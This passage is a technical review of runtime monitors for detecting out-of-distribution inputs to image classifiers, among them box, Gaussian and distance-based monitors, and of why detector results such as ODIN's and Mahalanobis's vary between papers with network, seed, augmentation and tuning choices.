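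### The comparison with softmax and activation patterns

Henzinger and colleagues compared the box monitor with softmax thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99. They point out that a softmax threshold is a special case of a box monitor. It watches only the output layer and has one box per class, which requires the probability of the predicted class to be between the threshold and 1 and doesn't restrict the other outputs. In their tests, both thresholds did poorly with few known classes, even when rescaled for the number of classes. The researchers also tried running the softmax check on images that the box monitor had accepted, but found no combination that was clearly better.

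Each softmax threshold gives one point on a ROC curve and the box monitor gives another, usually at a different false alarm rate, which makes them hard to compare. If the box monitor catches more novel images but also raises more false alarms, a softmax threshold of 0.95 or 0.999 might match it. A monitor is clearly better at the chosen settings only if it detects more novel images and raises fewer false alarms.

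The other monitor used for comparison was the activation-pattern monitor of Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka. It records only whether each neuron's output is above zero, so outputs of 0.1, 0, 2.1, −1.5 and 3.3 become the pattern 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The monitor stores all patterns from training and flags any image whose pattern is not among them. According to Cheng and colleagues, it can also tolerate patterns that differ from a stored one in a few positions. In the two-neuron example, every training input of class A has the pattern 1, 1. The input (0.2, 0.3) also has this pattern, so the activation-pattern monitor would accept it, although the box monitor flags it.

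Henzinger and colleagues could run the pattern monitor only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where it covered the last hidden layer of 40 neurons. The box monitor covered four or five layers in the same tests, so the comparison measures the combined benefit of boxes and extra layers. On the other network's 84-neuron layer, the pattern monitor ran out of memory at 8 gigabytes because of the logical formula it used to represent the patterns. Cheng and colleagues describe later work that stores the patterns as plain arrays and searches them on a graphics processor.

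On MNIST, the box monitor took 8 seconds to build, plus an average of 159 seconds for clustering, and 2 seconds to check the test images. The activation-pattern monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check the same images. The box monitor is therefore slower to build but faster to run, and running speed matters more once a system is in use.

### Why some bars show no false alarms

The main plots of Henzinger and colleagues include an additional version of the box monitor with no false alarms. They also used the test images of the known classes to build its boxes, then tested the monitor on the same images. A box monitor always accepts the images it was built from. They count a flag as a false alarm only if the network classified the image correctly, and the boxes enclosed every such image, so the number of false alarms had to be zero for any network and any dataset.

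They included this version to simulate what they call convergence, when no further image of a known class would enlarge the boxes and every alarm would therefore be genuine. They report that adding the test images often barely reduced the number of detections, and take this as a sign that more training data would remove false alarms with little loss of detections.

The evidence for this is weak because false alarms were measured on the same test images that had been added to the boxes. A monitor that memorised the neuron outputs of each known test image and accepted only exact matches would also have no false alarms on those images and would catch almost every novel one, but it would flag nearly every new image of a known class. A fairer test would add half of the known test images to the boxes and measure false alarms on the other half. Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 have 1,000 test images per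 class, which is enough to do this.

The false alarm rate of zero also depends on how the paper defines a false alarm. Misclassified images of known classes are not used to build the boxes, so the monitor may still flag these images. The usual definition would count those flags as false alarms, so the rate for this version could be above zero.

### Enlarging the boxes

A box monitor doesn't output a score, but changing the size of its boxes works like moving a threshold. Henzinger and colleagues calculate how much a box would have to grow to include each point outside it.

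In the two-neuron example, the box for class A is centred at (0.41, 0.48) and extends 0.11 to each side for the first neuron and 0.03 for the second. Suppose a familiar input gives 0.50 and 0.513. The second value is 0.033 from the centre, so the box would have to grow by 10% to include it. The flagged input (0.2, 0.3) is 0.18 from the centre at the second neuron, so the box would have to be six times as large to include it. Enlarging the box by 10% would therefore remove the false alarm and keep the correct alarm.

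They tested this on MNIST, with five known and five novel digits, and plotted the results for enlargement factors from 0 to about 0.45. Larger boxes produce fewer alarms, both true and false. At a factor of 0.09, which presumably means boxes 9% larger, the last false alarm disappeared, so further enlargement could only lose detections. A user who can accept some false alarms would choose a smaller factor, and software can automatically find the factor for a given false alarm rate.

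The factor of 0.09 also comes from the test images, but this does less harm here because enlargement fits only one number to them, whereas the version with no false alarms by construction fits two limits for each of several hundred neurons. The factor is the largest enlargement that any of about 5,000 correctly classified familiar digits needed to avoid a false alarm. By the ranking argument behind conformal prediction, the chance that the next such digit would need a larger one is at most about 1 in 5,000. The detection rate at 0.09 is still specific to these five novel digits.

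### More layers and other shapes

Henzinger and colleagues also compared all combinations of the last three hidden layers on MNIST. Monitoring more layers produced more alarms, and most of the extra alarms were correct. Combining layers helped most when there were few known classes. When there were many, the last hidden layer alone was almost sufficient. Part of this difference may arise because the plots show percentages of the whole test set, so any gain looks small when few images are novel.

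In another test, Henzinger and colleagues replaced the boxes with balls and with octagons. A ball has the same radius for every neuron, which they found too coarse because neurons vary over different ranges. An octagon is a box with additional limits on the sum and difference of each pair of neurons. In the two-neuron example, the training sums for class A range from 0.75 to 1.00. The new input (0.3, 0.7) has a sum of 1.01, so an octagon would flag it although the box accepts it.

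An octagon around the same points is never larger than the box, so it detects at least as many novel images and raises at least as many false alarms. For a layer of 40 neurons, the octagon has 3,200 limits and the box has 80, so a familiar image has more chances to fall outside the octagon. Boxes in four layers detected more novel images and raised fewer false alarms than octagons in one layer, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. This supports using boxes in several layers, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the shape, because the number of layers also differed.

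### How the Gaussian monitor works

Hashemi and colleagues replace the lowest and highest outputs with a mean and a standard deviation. For each class $c$ and each neuron $i$, they calculate the mean $\mu_i^c$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i^c$ of the neuron's outputs on training images. When the network assigns a new image to class $c$, neuron $i$ votes "familiar" if its output lies in the range

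$$[\mu_i^c - 2\sigma_i^c,\; \mu_i^c + 2\sigma_i^c]$$

For a normal distribution, this range contains about 95% of the values. The monitor adds up the votes in each layer and flags the image if any layer has too few.

For class A in the two-neuron example, the Gaussian ranges are about 0.24 to 0.56 and 0.44 to 0.52. The input (0.50, 0.513), which is just outside the box, gets both votes, and the input (0.2, 0.3) gets none. The Gaussian ranges are also less sensitive to odd training images, because one extreme image among 6,000 can double the width of a box but hardly changes the mean or the standard deviation.

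The monitor cannot require a unanimous vote. In a layer of 40 neurons, a familiar image would get about 38 votes on average. If the neurons were independent, about 84% of familiar images would get at least one vote against them. The false alarm rate therefore depends mostly on how many votes the monitor requires.

To check the assumption that neuron outputs are normally distributed, Hashemi and colleagues plotted the outputs of one random neuron from each of three layers on each dataset. They describe four of these 12 neurons as very close to a normal distribution and five as slightly different. They conclude that the outputs are at least closer to a normal distribution than to a uniform one. Twelve neurons are a small sample, but the method doesn't depend much on the exact shape of the distribution, because the vote threshold can compensate for ranges that are somewhat too narrow or too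 wide.

A more serious weakness is that each neuron votes separately. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons whose outputs usually rise and fall together. Suppose that both have mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.9. An image with outputs of 1.5 and −1.5 gets both votes, although such a combination almost never occurs in training. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlation into account, is

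$$M^2 = \frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

for two such neurons with correlation $\rho$. It gives about 6.7 for this image and only 1.5 for an image with outputs of 1.5 and 1.5. Hashemi and colleagues suggest this distance as future work.

They find it surprising that their Gaussian monitor does so well without using correlations, since the boxes are multi-dimensional. But a single box also checks each neuron separately against its own range. Only using several boxes captures some of the relationship between neurons, so the box monitor has less of an advantage here than it seems.

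### What the comparison found

The box monitor only accepts or flags each input, while the Gaussian monitor counts votes and can use any threshold. Hashemi and colleagues therefore matched the Gaussian monitor's "FAR" (probably a false discovery rate) to the box monitor's for each dataset and number of known classes before they compared detection rates. Matching false discovery rates has problems, but this improves on the earlier comparison with fixed softmax thresholds.

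According to their abstract, the Gaussian monitor performs better than the box monitor. Their description of the results is more cautious and calls it "mostly comparable or better", with a clear advantage in detection rate only on CIFAR-10. The scales of their plots give a rough idea of how much the results of the two monitors varied with the number of known classes:

| Dataset | Detection rate scale | "FAR" scale |
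|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 65–95% | 0–60% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30–90% | 10–70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10–90% | 20–90% |
| GTSRB | 86–98% | 10–60% |

Within most datasets, the results vary widely compared with the usual differences between new and old detectors. A single average over all numbers of known classes would therefore be a poor guide to the results for any one number. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that both monitors sometimes have low detection rates or many false alarms. They consider this a problem for industrial use and a reason to look for stronger methods.

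The comparison also changed the original box monitor. Hashemi and colleagues used its published parameters but applied both monitors to all fully connected hidden layers. This increased the number of monitored neurons on GTSRB from 84 to 324 and added the 320-neuron layer on MNIST. A box monitor that requires agreement between more layers flags more images, both in-distribution and out-of-distribution, which may partly explain the high detection rates on GTSRB. The results therefore apply to the box monitor with these layers, and the original choice of layers might have done better or worse.

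### Which layers helped the Gaussian monitor

In the MNIST layer study by Hashemi and colleagues, layers 5 to 8 are the four fully connected hidden layers. The table compares combinations of these layers with the first and last layer alone.

| Watched layers | Neurons | Detection rate | "FAR" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 320 | 44.6% | 8.7% |
| 8 | 40 | 73.5% | 6.4% |
| 7 and 8 | 120 | 76.4% | 6.8% |
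| 6 and 7 | 240 | 77.0% | 6.5% |
| 6, 7 and 8 | 280 | 79.5% | 7.5% |
| 5, 6, 7 and 8 | 600 | 80.0% | 9.8% |

Layer 5 has the most neurons and by far the lowest detection rate. This fits the common view that later layers respond more to what an image shows and less to its details. Monitoring all four layers gives the highest detection rate, but adding layer 5 to the other three raises detection by only half a percentage point and raises the "FAR" by 2.3 points. On a test with 5,000 ID and 5,000 OOD images, that would be about 25 more detections and about 110 more false alarms, whether the "FAR" is a false discovery rate or an ordinary false alarm rate.

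Hashemi and colleagues recommend watching fewer layers if the monitor has to be light, and suggest giving later layers more weight in the vote. Their study covers only MNIST, so the best layers may differ on other datasets.

### Distances instead of boxes

The monitor of Lukina and colleagues starts with the same clusters as the box monitor. It then measures how far a point $p$ is from the cluster centre $c$, in units of the box's half-width $r_i$ for each neuron:

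$$d(p) = \max_i \frac{|c_i - p_i|}{r_i}$$

If a class has several clusters, the monitor uses the smallest distance. It warns if this distance exceeds a threshold, which starts at 1 for each class. This is almost the same as enlarging the boxes, except that it measures from the average of the training points rather than the middle of the box. In the two-neuron example, the average for class A is (0.40, 0.48). The flagged input has a distance of 8 and the accepted one a distance of 1. The training input (0.2, 0.7) has a distance of 1.09, so this monitor would warn about one of its own training inputs, which the box monitor never does.

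The monitor also raises the threshold for a class during use if a person reports that a warning was wrong and fewer than 90% of recent warnings were correct. Before clustering, Lukina and colleagues also apply principal component analysis to the neuron outputs, which rotates the axes to follow the directions in which the outputs vary most. This helps when neurons are correlated. For the image with outputs of 1.5 and −1.5, one of the new axes measures the difference between the two outputs, and the image is 6.7 standard deviations from the mean on that axis.

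On MNIST, 81% of the distance monitor's warnings were correct, compared with 60% for the box monitor, 71% for a softmax threshold of 0.9 and 48% for random warnings. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 75% for the distance monitor, 61% for the box monitor and 53% for softmax. The distance monitor also did best on a fifth dataset, EMNIST, which has 47 classes of handwritten characters. The box monitor had lower precision (the share of warnings that were correct) than the softmax threshold on three of the five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB. Precision does not account for missed detections, but this result does not support a general advantage of box monitors over softmax.

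For the CIFAR-10 test, Lukina and colleagues also switched to a larger network, VGG16, pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet includes dogs, ships and aircraft, so the network's earlier layers had probably already learned features of the held-out CIFAR-10 classes. In an extended version from 2023, Lukina and colleagues added a way to retrain the network so that the monitor detects more. They report that this did not lower the network's accuracy.

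### Resolution boxes

Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, criticise the original box monitor for using the same clustering threshold for every class and layer, and for ignoring what the network does when it makes mistakes. Their monitor has two groups of boxes for each class, one built from training images that the network correctly assigned to the class and the other from images that it assigned there by mistake. If a new image falls in boxes of both groups, the verdict is "uncertain". If it falls only in a box of correctly classified images, the monitor accepts it. Otherwise, the monitor flags the image.

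Wu and colleagues measure how tightly the boxes fit by dividing the box around all points of a class into a grid and counting the cells that the smaller boxes touch. In their example, five points give a grid of 25 cells. The boxes around the two clusters touch four and three cells, so the *clustering coverage* is 28%. The remaining cells are empty space that a single box would have accepted.

The main test used a network trained on all ten digits, with 10,000 MNIST images as ID and 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images as OOD. It covered 480 monitors, one for each combination of 12 clustering thresholds, ten classes and four layers. Monitors on the output layer raised very few false alarms but missed many OOD images, although clothes look nothing like digits. Smaller clusters reduced the misses considerably for some classes but made no difference for 3, 5, 6 and 9. The original box monitor's threshold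 of 0.07 therefore did not suit every digit equally well.

Wu and colleagues report that a separate threshold for each class always gave a higher F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate in one number. We should expect some gain if they used the same images to choose the thresholds and calculate the score, because having more settings to choose from makes it easier to fit those images. They also found that the output layer was best on MNIST, while the fourth-to-last layer was usually best on Fashion-MNIST. They also tested CIFAR-10, but not GTSRB.

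### Box monitors in 2026

Researchers still develop box monitors, though recent tests use different data. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the accept-or-flag decision with a score. One version counts the values outside their limits in the closest box of the predicted class. In the two-neuron example, the input (0.2, 0.3) scores 2, and the one just outside the box scores 1. Another version adds up the distances to the limits, which gives the same inputs scores of 0.31 and 0.003.

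Counting violations makes it practical to use many small boxes. Yahiaoui and colleagues set the number of clusters per class to the square root of the number of training images in that class, which gives about 70 clusters of 70 images each on CIFAR-10. With so few images in a box and hundreds of watched values, most familiar images would probably break at least one limit. The original rule would flag every image that did, whereas a score based on the count can allow for a normal number of violations.

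The method was tested on OpenOOD with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset and a larger network, ResNet-18. The near-OOD sets were CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD sets were MNIST, SVHN, Places365 and a collection of textures. The method monitored values from the last layer before the output and summaries of convolutional layers, such as each channel's lowest and highest output.

| Watched layers | AUROC, far-OOD | AUROC, near-OOD |
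|---|---|---|
| Last layer before the output only | 92.5% | 90.0% |
| Plus two convolutional layers per block | 94.5% | 90.7% |
| Plus four convolutional layers per block | 95.5% | 90.7% |

Earlier layers helped with far-OOD images but hardly with near-OOD ones. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset, they lowered the near-OOD result from 79.6% to 76.2%. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that early layers respond to small-scale patterns, which near-OOD images share with the training images. The near-OOD result on CIFAR-10 was 90.7%, about the same as that of the nearest-neighbour detector in the tests by Novello and colleagues, so a box monitor with a graded score can match a strong machine-learning detector on this task. These figures cannot be compared with the 2019 results because those came from smaller networks and held-out classes.

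*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the box monitor to practical images, using it with a network that finds runways in pictures for aircraft landing. The boxes enclose the network's raw outputs for each detected object. This monitor is used to catch inputs that the network handles badly, while a separate detector looks for OOD images by checking four properties of the picture itself.

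## Why the same detector gets different numbers in different papers

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the softmax score on MNIST and got an AUROC of about 96% with Omniglot characters as OOD images and about 85% with typeface letters. Liang, Li and Srikant later repeated the test in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, as a baseline for their own detector, ODIN, and got 99.6% and 97.2%. They used the same score and datasets, and describe their network as the same classifier, with three layers of 256 neurons. Some detail missing from the descriptions must account for the gap.

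The same detector gets different numbers in different papers partly because researchers also pick a network, train it, prepare the images and choose the detector's settings. Each of these steps can change the result by more than the usual gap between an old detector and a new one.

### The network

Liang and colleagues tested softmax and ODIN on three CIFAR-10 networks of similar accuracy. With shrunken Tiny ImageNet photographs as OOD images and a false alarm rate of 5%, the detection rates were:

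| Network | Classification accuracy | Softmax | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 95.2% | 59.2% | 92.5% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 96.3% | 54.4% | 74.5% |
| Wide ResNet-40-4 | 95.7% | 37.7% | 50.9% |

ODIN beat softmax on every network, but it detected fewer out-of-distribution images on the Wide ResNet-40-4 than softmax did on the DenseNet. A reader who saw those two results in separate papers would conclude that softmax was the better detector.

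Papers that name the same network may also have used different versions of it. ResNet, for example, was designed for larger photographs, and programmers adapt it to CIFAR-10's small images in different ways, by changing the size of the filters or the number of pooling steps. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained three publicly available versions. All three classified between 92.9 and 94.5% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but with SVHN as the OOD set, a detector that uses the largest raw output as its score had AUROCs of 89.0%, 80.1% and 70.1%.

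A more accurate classifier doesn't always help the detector. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, compared two classifier designs, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The ResNets were more accurate, but softmax, ODIN and a third detector based on the raw outputs all did better on average with VGG.

### Random seed

Training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Szyc and colleagues trained ten ResNets on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their seeds. Classification accuracy hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.27 percentage points. The AUROC with SVHN as the OOD set changed far more for some detectors:

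| Detector | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 85.8% | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| Largest raw output | 84.4% | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Local outlier factor | 83.0% | 7.0 | 27.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.3% | 6.3 | 23.0 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.8% | 14.9 | 50.0 |

The last three detectors compare a late layer's outputs for an image with its outputs for training images. The local outlier factor compares how crowded the area around an image is with how crowded it is around the image's neighbours. The nearest-neighbour detector ranked first of seven on one network and last on another.

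Szyc and colleagues explain that training fixes the boundaries between classes fairly well, because classification depends on them, but constrains the layout of points within each class much less. Detectors that use a late layer have to model that layout from little data. The ResNets had about 2,000 outputs in that layer and 5,000 training images per class. The Mahalanobis distance requires a covariance matrix, which for 2,000 outputs has about two million distinct entries.

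The seed experiment also casts doubt on some of the paper's other comparisons. The nearest-neighbour detector had AUROCs of 92.5%, 93.6% and 88.9% on the three versions of ResNet, but there was only one network of each version, so those differences could easily come from the seed. The fall from 89.0% to 70.1% for the largest raw output is much too big to come from the seed.

Averages over ten networks can also differ widely. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the nearest-neighbour detector averaged 64.3% in the seed experiment and 82.1% in another experiment in the same paper, which changed the split between training and test images. The same method had come first in OpenOOD's near-OOD test for CIFAR-10 with 90.5%, although that test used a different network and also included Tiny ImageNet.

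### Training length and training images

Researchers often stop training when the classifier no longer improves. Szyc and colleagues saved their networks after every epoch and found that the AUROC on SVHN kept fluctuating long after classification accuracy had levelled off. The fluctuations were large enough to change the ranking of the detectors. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the AUROC was steadier and the ranking stayed the same.

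The next experiment pooled CIFAR-10's training and test images and split them at random ten times. Four of the seven detectors ranked first on SVHN in at least one split. Most papers use the official split, so the choice of split rarely explains why their numbers differ. But the result shows how much a ranking can depend on which images of a class are in the training set.

Augmentation, which means altering training images so that the network learns from more varied examples, had the largest effects. One method, MixUp, blends pairs of training images. The energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator, had an AUROC of 93.5% on SVHN after training with random cropping and padding, but only 29.1%, worse than guessing, after training with MixUp. The network trained with MixUp still classified 89.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The softmax score's AUROC fell only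 from 91.0% to 88.6%.

Shafaei and colleagues had found a milder effect with mirror images, their only augmentation. Leaving these out lowered every result by 3 to 4% without changing the detectors' ranking. Simple augmentation may therefore do little to distort a comparison of detectors, whereas MixUp can severely worsen one detector's results and barely affect another's.

The quality of the training labels may also affect a detector's results. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) examines 20 detectors on classifiers trained with unreliable labels, such as those from crowd workers or web pages. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have carefully checked labels, so the usual tests don't show whether unreliable labels change the results.

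### Image preparation and watched layers

The same OOD photographs can be easy or hard to detect depending on how researchers reduce them to the network's input size. In the ODIN paper, at a 5% false alarm rate, a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 detected 82.7% of patches cropped from Tiny ImageNet photographs but only 55.7% of the same photographs when they were shrunk instead. A table that lists the OOD set as "Tiny ImageNet" could be referring to either version. The resizing method also matters, as the experiments with shrunken LSUN images showed.

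The choice of layer can have an equally large effect. It changed the Gaussian monitor's detection rate on MNIST by up to 29 percentage points. Detectors with the same name may also use different layers, as do two versions that both appear in tables as "Mahalanobis". The original summed weighted distances from many layers, and its developers chose the weights using OOD images. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues wanted to test detectors without tuning them on OOD images, so they could not choose weights this way and used a single late layer instead.

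### How researchers tune ODIN

ODIN has two settings besides the threshold: the temperature $T$, which divides the raw outputs, and the perturbation size $\varepsilon$. At a temperature of 1, the score depends mostly on the gap between the two largest raw outputs, but at a high temperature it depends on the average gap between the largest output and all the others.

In the handbag example, the raw outputs were 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Suppose a real T-shirt gives 9.0, 5.0 and −3.0. At $T = 1$ the handbag scores 0.97 and the T-shirt 0.98. These scores are close because the second-largest output is 4 below the largest in both cases. The average gap between the largest output and the others is 4.25 for the handbag and 8 for the T-shirt. At $T = 1000$ the scores are 0.3343 and 0.3351. The difference is tiny, but it now reflects the T-shirt's larger average gap, and a detector only has to rank the images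 in the right order.

The perturbation changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score $S$:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

For a small $\varepsilon$, this raises $\log S$ by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the score is to the pixels. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tends to be larger for familiar images. For example, if a familiar and an unfamiliar image both score 0.80 and have gradient sums of 100 and 40 (invented numbers), then $\varepsilon = 0.0014$ raises their scores to about 0.92 and 0.85, and a threshold can separate them. The approximation fails if $\varepsilon$ is doubled, because it would put the first score above 1, which is impossible. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, too large a perturbation made detection worse.

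The best values therefore have to come from experiments. For each OOD set, Liang and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Set aside 1,000 of the OOD images.
2. Try ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 with each of 21 perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.004, which makes 210 combinations.
3. For each combination, set the threshold so that 5% of ID images raise a false alarm, and count how many of the 1,000 OOD images the detector misses.
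4. Keep the combination with the fewest misses and test it on the remaining OOD images.

Testing on separate images keeps settings that fit only the tuning images from raising the score. But the tuning and test images come from the same OOD set, so the detector is still tuned to the kind of unfamiliar image it will be tested on. An engineer who installs a detector doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar image it will receive, and a softmax detector with a threshold set on familiar images doesn't use that information.

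The settings chosen for ODIN differed between OOD sets and between networks. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the best perturbation was 0 for LSUN patches and 0.0014 for every other set. On the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, it was 0.0038 for LSUN patches. The best temperature for the photographs was 1000 on all the CIFAR-10 networks. Tajwar and colleagues found that a temperature of 1 was best for the same shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet files on another network, ResNet-34. They chose settings by AUROC instead of by misses at 5% false alarms, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, copying ODIN's published settings to a new network doesn't reproduce a tuned ODIN.

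### Tuning on surrogate images

The usual remedy is to tune on surrogate OOD images, from a source that does not appear in the final test. Noise, distorted training images or another dataset can serve as surrogates. Liang and colleagues tried this by tuning ODIN on each of their OOD sets and testing it on all the others. These are some of their detection rates on CIFAR-10 at 5% false alarms:

| Network and OOD test set | Tuned on the same set | Tuned on the worst other set | Softmax |
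|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, shrunken Tiny ImageNet | 92.5% | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| DenseNet, LSUN patches | 91.9% | 86.2% | 60.7% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, shrunken Tiny ImageNet | 74.5% | 67.1% | 54.4% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10, LSUN patches | 78.2% | 68.7% | 65.0% |

They conclude that the choice of tuning set seems unimportant. That is reasonable for the DenseNet, where ODIN remained far ahead of softmax whichever set they used, but too strong for the Wide ResNet. There, ODIN beat softmax on LSUN patches by 13.2 points after tuning on the same set, but by only 3.7 after tuning on shrunken Tiny ImageNet.

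It is also hard to guess which surrogate will work. For LSUN patches on the Wide ResNet, tuning on random noise gave a detection rate of 70.3%, slightly better than tuning on the shrunken photographs. This may be because cropping and shrinking leave different traces in an image, so photographs are not necessarily the closest match for other photographs.

Shafaei and colleagues built a benchmark, OD-test, around surrogate tuning. Each experiment uses three datasets. The network trains on the first, the researcher chooses the detector's threshold and other settings using the second, and the third supplies the OOD images for the final test. Their datasets included MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, as well as larger photographs and noise. They ran 308 three-dataset combinations for each detector and compared the results with 46 ordinary tests in which the second and third datasets were the same.

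The clearest case was a network trained directly to tell the first dataset from the second. It was nearly perfect on new images from those two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when a third dataset replaced the second. Half of the images in each test were OOD, so guessing gives 50%. Accuracy in such a test is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{D + (1-F)}{2}$$

where $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate. If the network still accepted almost all familiar images, it caught only about 36% of the new OOD images. It had learned what the second dataset looked like, which says little about unfamiliar images in general.

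Other detectors lost less, and detectors with more adjustable parts tended to lose the most. ODIN did best on larger, more varied images, but its average accuracy on them was below 80%. On small images such as MNIST digits, a simple comparison with the nearest training images was about as good as any other detector.

OD-test is a little harsher than it needs to be. It uses the second dataset to set the threshold as well as to choose the settings, so a good score can fail just because the threshold was chosen on different OOD images from those in the test. An engineer could avoid this by setting the threshold on familiar images alone. The results are also given as accuracies, which combine the detection rate and the false alarm rate, so a reader can't tell which of the two got worse.

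More recent work confirms that the best choice of layers depends on the data used for tuning. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, tuned a Mahalanobis detector that separately weights four groups of ResNet layers. They chose the weights on one OOD set and tested on all the others. Tuning favoured early layers for one medical dataset, middle layers for another, and later layers for ImageNet. Even two near-OOD sets for ImageNet led to different weights. They add that many detectors developed on CIFAR or ImageNet do markedly worse on new medical and industrial benchmarks, probably because their developers unintentionally adapted them to the familiar test sets.

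Their own detector, PRISM, avoids weights. It joins the outputs of early and late layers into one long list and finds the directions in which ID images vary most. The score is the distance to the nearest class along those directions, multiplied by how much of the image's outputs the directions can't account for. PRISM needs only ID images, and Krumpl and colleagues report the best average results across their benchmarks with one fixed configuration. That removes tuning for each OOD set, but somebody still has to choose the configuration, and choosing it after looking at benchmark results would bring back a weaker form of the same problem.

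### Rankings that change with the dataset

Rankings depend on the choice of datasets as well as on tuning. Tajwar and colleagues compared detectors on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, using the same type of network and the same settings for every pair. ODIN had a higher AUROC than softmax on 14 of the 16 pairs, and the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on 12. No detector beat any other on all 16. A paper that tested only three or four of these pairs could have presented either ODIN or the Mahalanobis detector as the winner.

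When they trained the networks on only a tenth of the images, the Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN on just 3 pairs. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix from few images. A study with little training data may therefore rank the two detectors in the opposite order.

Even when ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector were tuned with OOD images, no detector won on every pair. Mahalanobis won 11 of 16 pairs with all the training data and 6 with a tenth of it. Plain softmax also beat tuned ODIN on two pairs. This could not have happened on the same network, because the ODIN settings tried included a temperature of 1 with no perturbation, which is identical to plain softmax. The numbers probably come from different training runs.

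Two invented datasets show that the disagreement is not just an accident of training. Each consists of points on a plane, with two familiar classes on either side of a boundary:

- In the first, the OOD points lie far from the boundary and from all familiar points. A classifier is very confident about points far from its boundary, so softmax has an AUROC of 0%. A detector that measures the distance to the nearest training point has 100%.
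- In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray familiar points. Softmax has an AUROC of 100% because the classifier is unsure there. The distance detector has 32.5% because the stray points make the OOD points seem familiar.

Both detectors work as designed in both cases. Which one does better depends on where the OOD images lie, which nobody knows in advance for real images.

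### Sampling error and variation between networks

A published rate has two sources of random error. The first is the limited number of test images. With 10,000 independent images, the 95% margin of error is about 0.4 percentage points for a false alarm rate of 5% and about 0.8 points for a detection rate of 25%.

Szyc and colleagues measured this error by keeping one CIFAR-10 network and drawing 10,000 of about 72,000 SVHN images at random, 100 times. They report the true negative rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but don't state which images are positive. For softmax, this rate averaged 27.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. If ID images are positive, it is the detection rate at 5% false alarms, and the usual formula, adjusted for the images that the draws share, gives a standard deviation of 0.41 points. The formula fits the other six detectors about as well, so ID images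 are almost certainly the positive ones.

(The main paper's table of AUROCs for this experiment seems to have the headings for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 swapped. It lists softmax at 78.3% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The supplement has 86.7%, which fits the average of 85.8% in the seed experiment.)

The second source of error is the network. Over the ten seeds, the standard deviation of the detection rate was 2.2 points for softmax, 12.2 for the local outlier factor and 19.2 for the nearest-neighbour detector. Retraining the network changed the softmax result about five times as much as drawing new OOD images did. The nearest-neighbour results ranged over 46.7 points. If nine networks had performed similarly and one badly, the standard deviation would have been only about 14 points, so several networks must have been close to each extreme.

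More test images reduce only the first kind of error. Reducing the second requires training more networks and averaging the results. With ten networks, the standard error of the average detection rate is about 0.7 points for softmax and 6 points for the nearest-neighbour detector. Gaps between leading detectors are often smaller than this. In the OpenOOD results that Szyc and colleagues cite, the best detector for CIFAR-10 led the second by 0.1 points of AUROC on far-OOD images and by 2.5 points on near-OOD images.

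Running both detectors on the same networks makes a comparison much more precise, because a network that is bad for one detector may be bad for the other too. On CIFAR-100 images, the energy score averaged 87.77% over the ten ResNets and the largest raw output averaged 87.74%, each with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. The energy score was higher on all ten networks, which the nearly equal averages don't show. Its advantage is consistent for this kind of network but far too small to matter in use. Results from two papers can be compared this way only if both used the same trained networks.

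### What a paper has to state

To compare a detection rate and a false alarm rate with those in another paper, a reader needs six facts:

1. How the paper defines both rates and which images count as OOD.
2. Which ID and OOD images it used, including any held-out classes, the number of images and the method of cropping or resizing.
3. The exact version of the network, how long it trained and with what augmentation, and its classification accuracy.
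4. The watched layers and the value of every detector setting.
5. Which images the researchers used to choose the settings and the threshold.
6. How many networks they trained, and how much the results varied between them.

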